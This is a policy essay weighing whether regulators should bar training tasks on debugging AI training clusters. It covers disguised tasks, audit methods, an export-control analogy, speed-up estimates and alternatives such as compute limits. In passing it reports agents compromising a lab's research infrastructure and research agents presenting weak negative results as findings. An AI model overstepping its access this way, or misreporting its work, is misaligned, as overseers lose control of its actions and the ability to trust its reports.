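In one example task, a training job hangs because one rank leaves a step early and the others wait for it. A developer could replace the neural network with a simulation of heat spreading through metal, in which the processes also combine their numbers at every step. The developer could also replace NCCL with MPI, use eight ordinary processes instead of thousands of GPUs, and record the task's purpose as support for scientific computing.

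The converted task passes the vocabulary, workload, scale and purpose tests, but the agent still has to find the process that diverged and fix the code that caused it. The stated purpose may even be true, because scientists do have this problem. A regulator could not exclude the converted task without also excluding many real scientific debugging tasks.

After the conversion, the agent no longer practises reading NCCL's error messages, although it can learn much of that from public manuals. Some faults also appear only on large systems, so a developer that shrank every task would leave those out.

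The conversion doesn't work for faults that appear only as worse learning, because a heat simulation has no optimizer state to restore and no training loss to interpret. The workload test is therefore harder to evade for skills specific to training than for skills that other fields share.

Rewording a task would not defeat the measured-effect test, but a developer could manipulate the measurement by dividing its tasks into batches too small to raise the score noticeably, or by choosing test incidents that looked nothing like its training tasks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list this kind of problem under Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target for compliance, people optimise for the measure instead of the outcome behind it. To prevent this, an independent auditor would have to choose the incidents, keep them secret and test the tasks together.

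### What an auditor would need to see

An auditor who examined only purchases would miss the tasks developers build themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently.

Developers can also generate tasks automatically. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns a topic into a machine learning research task, with a data set, baseline code and a way to score the result, without human supervision. The pipeline produced 555 verified environments from 1,000 topics, and GPT-5 never improved on the baseline in 195 of them. A similar pipeline for cluster faults could produce tasks that no supplier had sold and no employee had read.

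To apply the five tests, an auditor would need:

- every task that contributed to an update of the model's weights, with its environment and grader, including successful attempts that the developer reused for supervised fine-tuning;
- the programs and instructions that generated any automatic tasks;
- design documents from before the developer built the tasks, to check their stated purpose;
- records that connect each training job's computing time to the tasks it used;
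- checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, to measure the effect.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI companies to have roughly this access, including to training processes, the allocation of computing power, internal records and staff interviews. They describe a "completeness problem": it is difficult to confirm that a company has disclosed everything relevant. They divide audits into four levels of assurance. Only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company, and neither of the top two is feasible yet. An auditor today could classify the tasks a developer disclosed but could not prove that there were no others.

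Computing records would help an auditor find hidden tasks only if they were detailed enough to examine individual jobs. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, of about $2,400 in computing per task during reinforcement learning. At that rate, a thousand hidden tasks would use $2.4 million of computing, or about 0.01 percent of the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. A gap that small would not show up in the company's accounts.

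#### Looking for traces in the model

Training leaves some evidence in the model itself. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an auditor could tell that a developer had trained on a particular problem. The method runs the finished model and the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning on the problem many times, then compares how often each succeeds and how differently they behave.

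On mathematics problems, the method had an AUC of around 0.8, meaning it would rank a random problem from the training set above a random problem from outside it about 80 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. On tool-use tasks, the AUC was around 0.7. The method worked less well on ones the earlier checkpoint could already solve, because training had changed little on those problems.

These scores are too low to prove a violation involving a single task, though weak signals from many related tasks might together be enough. A bigger limitation is that the auditor can only test for tasks it already has. It could investigate if a supplier complained that a developer had used the supplier's cluster tasks without permission, but it could not discover an in-house task it had never seen.

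#### Re-running the training

An auditor could also check whether the disclosed tasks really produced the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the basic method, in which a verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. If the result matches the later checkpoint, the developer's account is probably accurate for that part of training. The verifier must also read the code, because a cheating developer could write a program that overwrites the weights with the expected values.

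According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), partial re-running can verify practically every property of a training run, including its data. This requires the operator to give the complete training record to a data centre that both sides trust. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tests a similar method on fine-tuning, which also requires showing the auditor the checkpoints, training states and batches of data. Keeping a company's weights and private data hidden during such an audit is still a goal for future work.

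Reinforcement learning complicates this because the model generates its own attempts as it trains. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that one of the measures it discusses doesn't apply to such training. A developer would at least have to save the attempts and their scores so the auditor could use them to recompute the updates. The auditor could then repeat a sample of the tasks to check that the scores were genuine.

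Re-running can show which tasks produced a model, but somebody still has to decide whether the rule excludes those tasks. The draft treaty would place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, such as those with projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Auditors working alongside the developers could ask why a team had turned a training failure into a heat simulation, because the finished task would not show the reason.

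### How US export controls handle dual-use parts

Export controls face a similar problem with parts, since a pump or a piece of software may work equally well in military and civilian aircraft. Many US controls apply to items "specially designed" for a controlled use. *Part 772*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines the term in two steps, known informally as catch and release.

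The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance. It also catches any part, accessory or software for use with a product on the control lists. A garage door opener's coded signal, for example, could in principle set off an explosive, but the opener is not specially designed for that because its range is short and its coding is less advanced than a detonator usually needs.

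The second step releases a part or piece of software that meets any of six conditions. It always releases screws, bolts and other simple parts. It also releases a part that does the same job, equally well, as one used in an uncontrolled or lightly controlled product already in production. Other conditions release parts developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products, or for general use, but the exporter needs documents from the time of development, such as design plans, marketing plans or contracts.

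BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) illustrates the production release with a fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft. The release still applies if the manufacturer changes the pump only so that it fits into a military aircraft, but not if the manufacturer also uses stronger materials so that it can pump at higher pressure. The original reason for developing the part doesn't matter under this release.

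A similar rule for training tasks would exclude any task that depicts a large AI training run unless the same lesson already appeared in ordinary operations work. A hang caused by one stuck process would be allowed, because climate models and serving systems have the same fault. A corrupt checkpoint would be allowed if the problem was a damaged file, which resembles a failed database backup, but not if it was missing optimizer state, which has no ordinary equivalent. The rule would also allow a straggler caused by a bad network card and exclude one caused by an uneven division of the model's layers. Unlike any of the five tests, this rule would limit the exclusion mostly to skills specific to training.

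In the export rule, the government deliberately avoided subjective criteria, such as whether a part is "insignificant", and listed the exempt parts instead. Exporters can work through the definition with BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*. They can also ask for an official decision that a part isn't "specially designed", which requires the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State to agree. An exclusion rule could borrow the list of exemptions, the requirement for documents from the time of development, and the right to ask for an official decision.

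The comparison fails in several places. BIS starts from a detailed list of controlled items. One entry covers bellows-sealed valves at least 5 millimetres in size and made entirely of certain metals. Nobody has written a comparable list of the abilities that make up AI research and development. The effect of a training task also depends on the model and on the other tasks in the set, whereas a pump's pressure is the same whoever buys it.

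Official rulings would also be slow for this purpose. Three departments can take the time to discuss a component that a manufacturer will sell for years, but a developer can generate hundreds of tasks from a list of topics. Regulators would therefore have to rule on families of tasks, and developers would then argue about which family a task belonged to.

The release for parts with two intended uses would cause the most trouble. An exporter qualifies by showing that it developed the part for both kinds of product, regardless of the share of sales that goes to each. Before building a set of cluster tasks, an AI developer could truthfully write that the trained model would serve cloud customers and also maintain the developer's own training runs. Under the export rule, that statement would help exempt the tasks, even though it describes the use that an exclusion rule is meant to prevent.

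## What would excluding these tasks gain and cost?

Regulators could exclude all distributed-systems debugging tasks from training, only those set in AI training clusters, or none. Either exclusion would slow AI development only if it left agents worse at repairing training runs and if those repairs hold up development. Either exclusion would also leave agents worse at repairs that nobody wants to slow down.

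### The speed-up from perfect diagnosis

Suppose a project to build a model takes 100 days, and for five of them it stands still while somebody works out why a job failed. If f is the share of time lost this way, an agent that diagnosed every fault instantly would make the project

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. With f at 0.05 the result is 1/0.95, or 1.053, so the project would take 95 days and run about 5 percent faster. That is a generous figure for a well-run cluster, since Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost 3 to 5 percent of its time to interruptions of every kind.

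| Project time lost to diagnosis | Speed-up if an agent removes all of it | Speed-up if an agent removes half |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% | 33% |

A developer can get this gain only once, because after an agent has removed the delay, a better agent has no delay left to remove. Doubling the speed of a project would take about 14 separate improvements of 5 percent each.

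An exclusion rule would withhold less than the full 5 percent time saving, because agents would still learn some debugging from permitted tasks. Suppose an agent trained on cluster tasks removed 90 percent of the delay and an agent trained without them removed 70 percent. The project would take 95.5 days with the first and 96.5 with the second, so the rule would slow it by one day.

### Freed experts and larger runs

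That calculation counts only the days when the project was stalled. It leaves out the work engineers could have done instead of debugging, and that work may be worth more.

One way to estimate this is a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses to study the pace of AI research. Software progress, meaning better algorithms and code, is proportional to

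labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour includes work by people and by AI, and compute is the computing power used for research. Suppose debugging takes up 10 percent of the research staff's time. Freeing that time would multiply useful labour by 1/0.9, or 1.11, and progress by 1.11^0.55, or 1.06. Recovering 5 percent of the machine time as well would bring the total gain to about 8 percent.

Averages understate the value of people whom others have to wait for. An expert might be able to handle ten hard cases a week and receive nine. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula puts the average time from arrival to solution at 1/(10 − 9), or one week. If an agent takes three of the nine cases, the average for the other six falls by three-quarters, to 1/(10 − 6), or a quarter of a week. A lab with long queues for its infrastructure experts could therefore gain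 more than 8 percent.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) suggests that agents have already shortened such queues at OpenAI. Staff reported that coding agents "excel at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure", which OpenAI calls a meaningful bottleneck. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them so it could improve other systems. Posts also declined in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions.

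This is good evidence that agents free experts for other work. It is weaker evidence about cluster debugging, because researchers ask for help with many problems besides hung jobs and broken nodes. OpenAI also doesn't estimate how much sooner any project finished.

Better engineering might also make larger runs possible. For example, Meta's redesign for about 100,000 GPUs would make a run at that scale about 1.8 times as fast. An agent that could invent such designs would matter far more than one that could only find broken GPUs. Fault tolerance is therefore the strongest candidate for exclusion among the four kinds of cluster task, at least when the task requires inventing a recovery method rather than repairing an existing one.

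### Is engineering or ideas the tighter limit?

The case for exclusion is stronger if engineering holds AI research back more than a shortage of good ideas does. Recent evidence on this is mixed.

AI is already speeding up its own development, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included.

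Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Readers would look there for the effect of infrastructure failures.

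Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power so they can test their extra ideas. Counting that purchase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

Even on METR's figures, cluster debugging could account for only a small part of the doubling. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much more productive researchers must have become. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and if compute and labour matter equally, labour must grow by the square of that speedup, a factor of about four to nine. Freeing 10 percent of the staff's time multiplies labour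 by only 1.11.

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and she describes her estimates as very uncertain. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code is as good as before, all his models imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. But both estimates cover help with a large part of a researcher's work, and repairing clusters is a small piece of that.

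Tests of whole research projects suggest that AI agents lack good judgement more than engineering skill. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI model credit, and further credit for GPUs. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors reviewed the results and firmly rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

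The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Better cluster debugging would not have fixed any of these problems. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. However, a second model given one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

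Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found that AI models struggled with both ideas and execution. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably read the original paper came closer but still fell short, so knowing the idea was not enough.

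These models failed at execution, which here meant implementing and tuning a training method. A model could be excellent at finding dead network links and still fail at that. The result is a reason to exclude tasks that practise building new training methods, but it gives little reason to exclude tasks that involve debugging hung jobs.

Agents can double a company's pace while failing at research because people at the labs still supply most of the judgement. At OpenAI, people choose the priorities, and very little of what agents write is high-level planning. The tests of research ability also used older models than the ones METR could see. Most likely, engineering was a serious limit and AI has loosened it, so ideas and compute now limit the remaining work more. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort, and thinks compute may become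 more important. If this is right, the speed-up from better cluster debugging will shrink over time unless much larger runs bring new kinds of failure.

### How else could a developer get its clusters repaired?

A developer that couldn't train agents on cluster tasks would have other ways to fix its clusters. The simplest is to rely on its human experts, and a frontier developer can afford to hire more.

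Fixed diagnostic software, such as the tool that compares Flight Recorder logs, can replace part of an agent's work by handling familiar failures. But as Liu and colleagues point out, new features keep creating failures that nobody has written a rule for, so experts would still have to spend their time diagnosing those.

Developers could also remove most of the need for the excluded skill by adopting a central controller like PyTorch Monarch's. Such a controller could prevent mismatched operations, which cause almost all of the watchdog timeouts at Meta, although hardware and infrastructure would still fail. An exclusion rule might encourage developers to adopt these designs sooner.

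All three substitutes work best for large companies, so the rule would have the least effect on the developers it is supposed to slow.

### Who would bear the cost?

#### Companies that run ordinary services

Excluding all distributed-systems debugging would affect any organisation that uses an agent to keep its systems running. The harm is only the extra time an outage lasts because the agent had less practice. A perfect diagnosis would have saved only some of the Cloudflare incident's six and a half hours, because the company also had to rebuild its database replicas.

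The yearly cost to one company is

outages per year × extra hours per outage × cost per hour

If a company had 12 serious outages a year, lost $50,000 for each hour of downtime, and took half an hour longer to fix each outage because these tasks were excluded, it would lose an extra $300,000 a year. A thousand such companies would lose $300 million. These inputs are invented, and the extra time is the least certain. Comparing models B and C in the experiment described earlier would help to measure that time, because B practises on ordinary incidents and C doesn't.

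The extra time could be large for the hardest faults. Engineers took weeks or months to pinpoint many of the slow-hardware faults that Gunawi and colleagues collected, so an agent that was even modestly better at debugging might save days.

#### Academic clusters and smaller developers

A narrower exclusion would spare most of these companies, but it would affect people who train models with few infrastructure experts. On Lablup's 504-GPU cluster, typical downtime was 1.4 hours longer without automatic retries. If each of the 17 failures had stopped the whole cluster, the extra downtime would have totaled about 24 hours, or 12,000 GPU-hours. That comparison involves retries rather than trained agents, but it shows how much a small operator can lose when recovery is slower.

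Staff time probably matters more. Suppose one member of a four-person university team spends two days a week on cluster problems, while a company with 1,000 researchers employs 20 people full-time on the same work. Debugging takes 10 percent of the university team's labour and 2 percent of the company's. If both lose a good debugging agent, the university team loses five times as much relative to its size.

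Most small teams use models from large developers instead of training their own agents, so an exclusion rule aimed at those developers would also affect the universities and hospitals that buy their products. These teams could still give existing models written instructions like AMD's, which would reduce the loss.

#### Safety researchers

Some researchers train models to learn how models deceive people or how to correct them, and they face the same hangs and failed restarts. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. By the same reasoning, a rule that kept agents from learning to debug would slow safety work as well as other work.

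If excluding these tasks slowed safety and capabilities research equally, safety research would not fall further behind, and society would have more time to prepare. But the exclusion might slow safety research more. A safety group outside the large labs probably has few infrastructure experts and would depend more on agents, while a frontier developer could turn to its own staff. However, failures that appear only across thousands of GPUs don't affect experiments that fit on one node, so groups doing small experiments would lose little.

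### The case for each policy

Excluding all distributed-systems debugging would limit transfer better than the narrower rule, because agents could no longer learn the skill by debugging database outages. It would also make banned tasks harder to disguise, because a developer couldn't keep the task by replacing the neural network with a heat simulation.

The main objection is that excluding these tasks would harm a wide range of businesses while slowing AI development by a few percent at most. A supporter could reply that those businesses would still have human engineers, current models and whatever debugging skill agents learn from ordinary coding. But if coding tasks teach agents enough debugging to protect a hospital's database, they probably also teach them a good deal about repairing a training cluster, which weakens the case for the exclusion.

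Excluding only training-cluster tasks sacrifices much less, and supporters can argue that even a small delay is worth having when AI development is accelerating. The rule would also have the most effect in limiting the skills that permitted tasks teach least, such as diagnosing a loss spike or recovering from lost optimizer state.

The objection to excluding these tasks is that permitted tasks would teach most of the same skills. Supporters could respond by limiting the exclusion to faults that require knowledge of how a model learns. That would be easier to defend, but it would not cover most hangs, hardware faults and scheduling problems, which make up most of cluster debugging.

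If the ban covered neither distributed-systems debugging nor cluster debugging, agents could improve at work that many people need, and regulators could concentrate on tasks closer to research. Saving developers a day on a 100-day project is a small drawback if the rule can stop them from training agents to choose experiments or invent training methods.

Critics would expect developers to exploit the exemption. A team could label a task about making a model learn faster as "performance debugging", and the two are hard to separate, as Ant Group's padded matrix showed. The exemption could cover only tasks that reward an agent for restoring a job to its earlier speed and correct behaviour. Tasks that reward training a better model or setting a new speed record would stay excluded, whatever their label. This would block the most obvious relabelling, but a developer could still build a slow job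 on purpose and call the improvement a repair.

The critics' deeper worry is that many small exemptions add up. Cluster repair, test writing and data cleaning might each speed up AI research by 5 percent, and 14 such gains, compounded, would roughly double its pace. A regulator who judged each exemption separately could approve all of them. But this argument applies equally to ordinary coding tasks, and a rule that prevented all such gains would have to exclude most of the tasks that make an agent useful.

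### Limiting compute or use instead

#### Computing power

Tadepalli concludes that his analysis favours rules that restrict compute for research and development. Greenblatt's formula can be used to compare a compute limit with an exclusion. If freeing 10 percent of labour would speed up progress by 6 percent, cutting research compute by 12 percent would cancel the gain, since 0.88^0.45 is about 1/1.06. If the exclusion blocked only a fifth of the gain, because permitted tasks would teach most of the skill anyway, a compute cut of about 2.5 percent would have the same effect as the exclusion.

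A regulator who wanted a large slowdown could keep lowering a limit on compute, whereas excluding cluster tasks produces no further slowdown once all of them are excluded. A compute limit would also let agents learn to repair a hospital's servers. However, it would restrict safety experiments unless the regulator exempted them, and inspectors would have to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers.

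A limit that covers only some models may achieve little. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI imposed extra security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, the GPU capacity used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but other models used about 85 percent of the freed capacity. This is limited evidence, because it covers one week at one company and the restrictions were meant to improve security, not slow development. But an exclusion rule would probably cause a similar shift, moving GPUs from training agents on cluster failures to training them on other tasks, some of which might improve an agent's research ability more.

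OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. Some other research continued. A pause like that delays the affected training by 14 days, compared with the one day lost to the exclusion in the 100-day example.

#### Use of the finished ability

Limits on customer use would still let the developer use a well-trained debugging agent, and the developer can do the most to speed up AI research with it. A rule on internal use would instead stop the developer's research staff from using the agent on frontier training runs, while still letting hospitals and cloud companies use it.

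Companies already collect some of the information such a rule would need. OpenAI sorts its researchers' use of agents into six phases of work, including running training jobs and hardware. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how compute is allocated. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data.

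With that access, evaluators could check whether an agent had repaired a frontier training run. They would be examining logs of real work, so they would not have to guess what a simulated database outage might teach. The developer would find it harder to comply, because it may use the same agent to maintain the cluster that trains its models and the cluster that serves its customers, and a broken network switch can take down both.
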